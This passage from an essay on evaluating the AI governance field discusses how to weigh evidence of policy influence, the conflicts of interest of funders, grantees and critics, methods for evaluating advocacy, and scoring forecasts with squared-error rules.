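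Several independent cases would be stronger evidence than one. Three successes like this one would raise the belief to 89%, and three failures would lower it to 16%. But the cases since 2022 are not independent, because Trump's election contributed to the end of Biden's order, the weaker American institute, the looser chip controls and the American refusal to sign the Paris declaration. Counting three of these setbacks as separate failures lowers the belief to 16%, but if they are really one event, the right figure is nearer 36%. If the election was equally likely to undo sound and unsound strategies, it is not evidence either way, and the belief should stay at 50%.

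The successes are not independent evidence either. ChatGPT made officials in London, Washington and Brussels willing to listen within a few months of each other, so the chances to influence policy there in 2023 should not be counted as separate confirmations that the field had prepared well.

The final step, from a lasting decision to lower risk, is the hardest to learn about. For example, a policy might either cut the risk of a catastrophe over some period from 10% to 5% or do nothing. A period without a catastrophe is then 95% likely if the policy works and 90% likely if it doesn't. Someone who started at even odds should, after such a period, be about 51% confident that the policy works.

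### Funders, grantees and opponents as judges

People who know enough to judge the field usually have a stake in the verdict. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of work that had probably helped included projects it had funded, such as CSET's. A foundation has an interest in believing its money did some good, but it also sees proposals, failures and private reports that outsiders don't.

Grantees and participants want their next grant or job. The man who counted researchers and advocates ran an advocacy group, and Rajkumar's own biography credits him with co-founding the institute. Both accounts may be right, but they come from people with a stake in them.

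Opponents exaggerate for different reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that the two publics differ, but not that a foundation caused the difference. Sacks comes from venture capital and has long wanted light regulation. Byline Times (2023) made a different criticism, presenting Christiano's past ties to OpenAI and Open Philanthropy as grounds for concern about the British taskforce.

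Opponents who want to alarm people about the field and grantees who want funding both benefit if it looks powerful, so their agreement that it was influential is weaker evidence than it seems. Some real influence also goes unrecorded, because people who advise officials privately often can't describe what they did without losing the officials' trust.

People inside the movement also judge each other. In an online discussion in late 2023, a participant who worked at OpenAI argued that those most pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT had been far too pessimistic and should revise their views more than they had. The participant also thought advisers in Washington had been too slow to speak openly about AI takeover after ChatGPT changed the mood. Declaring a conflict of interest, the participant added that the AI safety community had been too pessimistic about OpenAI's practice of releasing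 models gradually.

One of the pessimists replied that between about 2018 and 2021 he had expected little from policy. He accepted that he had been wrong to think no development would alarm people much before it was too late. But he said his main objection at the time was that he knew of no policy that seemed likely to help, and that people were seeking positions of power without a clear idea of what to do with them. He thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been justified, because governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive.

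Events in 2023 refuted the forecast that governments would not pay attention, but they did not settle whether that attention would reduce the risk. This distinction, which the reply usefully makes, returns to Muehlhauser's question about sign uncertainty. The same standard should apply to the optimists. They were right that governments would pay attention, but several of the resulting policies have weakened since 2025.

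### How evaluators judge other advocacy

Charities that deliver services can measure their results more easily than advocacy groups can. A food bank can count meals every day, and researchers can compare towns with and without one. Teles and Schmitt argued that these methods are almost useless for advocacy, and compared two American campaigns to explain why. Supporters of health-care reform and of limits on carbon emissions both spent years building coalitions, winning over businesses and working out proposals. Congress passed the health reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mostly luck.

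They advised funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over the longest practical period, and to tolerate many failures if a few grants succeed. They also wanted funders to check whether reforms had lasted. Airline deregulation lasted, but the 1986 tax reform was gradually undone. Since funders can't wait indefinitely to find out, they should at least ask whether advocates have a plausible plan for protecting what they win.

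Teles and Schmitt's most radical suggestion was to evaluate advocates instead of particular campaigns, by looking at how well an organisation reads politics and adapts. This resembles Allan Dafoe's view that research matters mainly for the people it trains. A drawback is that Teles and Schmitt want evaluators with deep knowledge and strong networks of trust, and in a field as small as AI governance those people are mostly the funders and their grantees. A portfolio also offers less protection if one election can damage half of it.

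Other evaluators rely less on judgement. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a framework that rates a project on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions. In another reply in the Review, advocacy evaluators say they get clients to state their assumptions about how change will happen, then later check which were wrong. Checking assumptions suits AI governance best, because it still works when the final outcome is decades away.

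### Forecasts and failure conditions

The early authors did write down some of their assumptions, but seldom in a form that anyone could score. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* gives dates for an AI crunch time, but Muehlhauser added that he would not argue for his guesses there. Small additions would have made the early claims much easier to check:

| Claim at the time | What would have made it easier to score |
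|---|---|
| About 80% of research value lies outside the written product (Dafoe, 2020) | A list of posts that people from the field should hold by 2025, and a number that would count as failure |
| A crunch time this century would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 (Muehlhauser, 2021) | A definition of when it has begun, and a probability that it begins before 2030 |
| Advisers can correct officials who care too much about technological superiority (Open Philanthropy, 2019) | A warning sign, such as former staff helping to carry out a policy meant to maximise the American lead |
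| AI companies may pledge their windfall profits (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) | A date by which at least one leading company should have signed |

The warning sign in the third row is easy to think of now because it happened, so someone has to write such conditions down beforehand. Siegmann and Anderljung came closer to doing this with their forecasts about EU law, which were specific enough to check four years later.

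Forecasts stated as probabilities are simple to score. One common method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One forecast proves little, but a few dozen would show whether a funder's judgement was better than answering 50% every time.

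Before making a grant, funders could also write down how likely they think the policy is to go ahead without their money. Hindsight could not then distort an estimate like the 60% in the British example, though the estimate might still be wrong.

People avoid publishing the conditions under which their strategy would fail because opponents could use them to decide where to apply pressure, and because an official may not want to appear in someone's forecast. An independent group could largely avoid both problems by keeping the records private until an agreed date.

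It is harder to know which questions to forecast. Nobody in 2020 could have listed the White House accord or the Hugging Face break-in, and ChatGPT made parts of the survey of intermediate goals out of date within weeks. More general questions would have stayed useful for longer, such as whether a policy the field had helped to write would still be in force two years after a change of government. Anyone estimating the probability of that in 2020 would have had to think about what happens to a policy after it is adopted.
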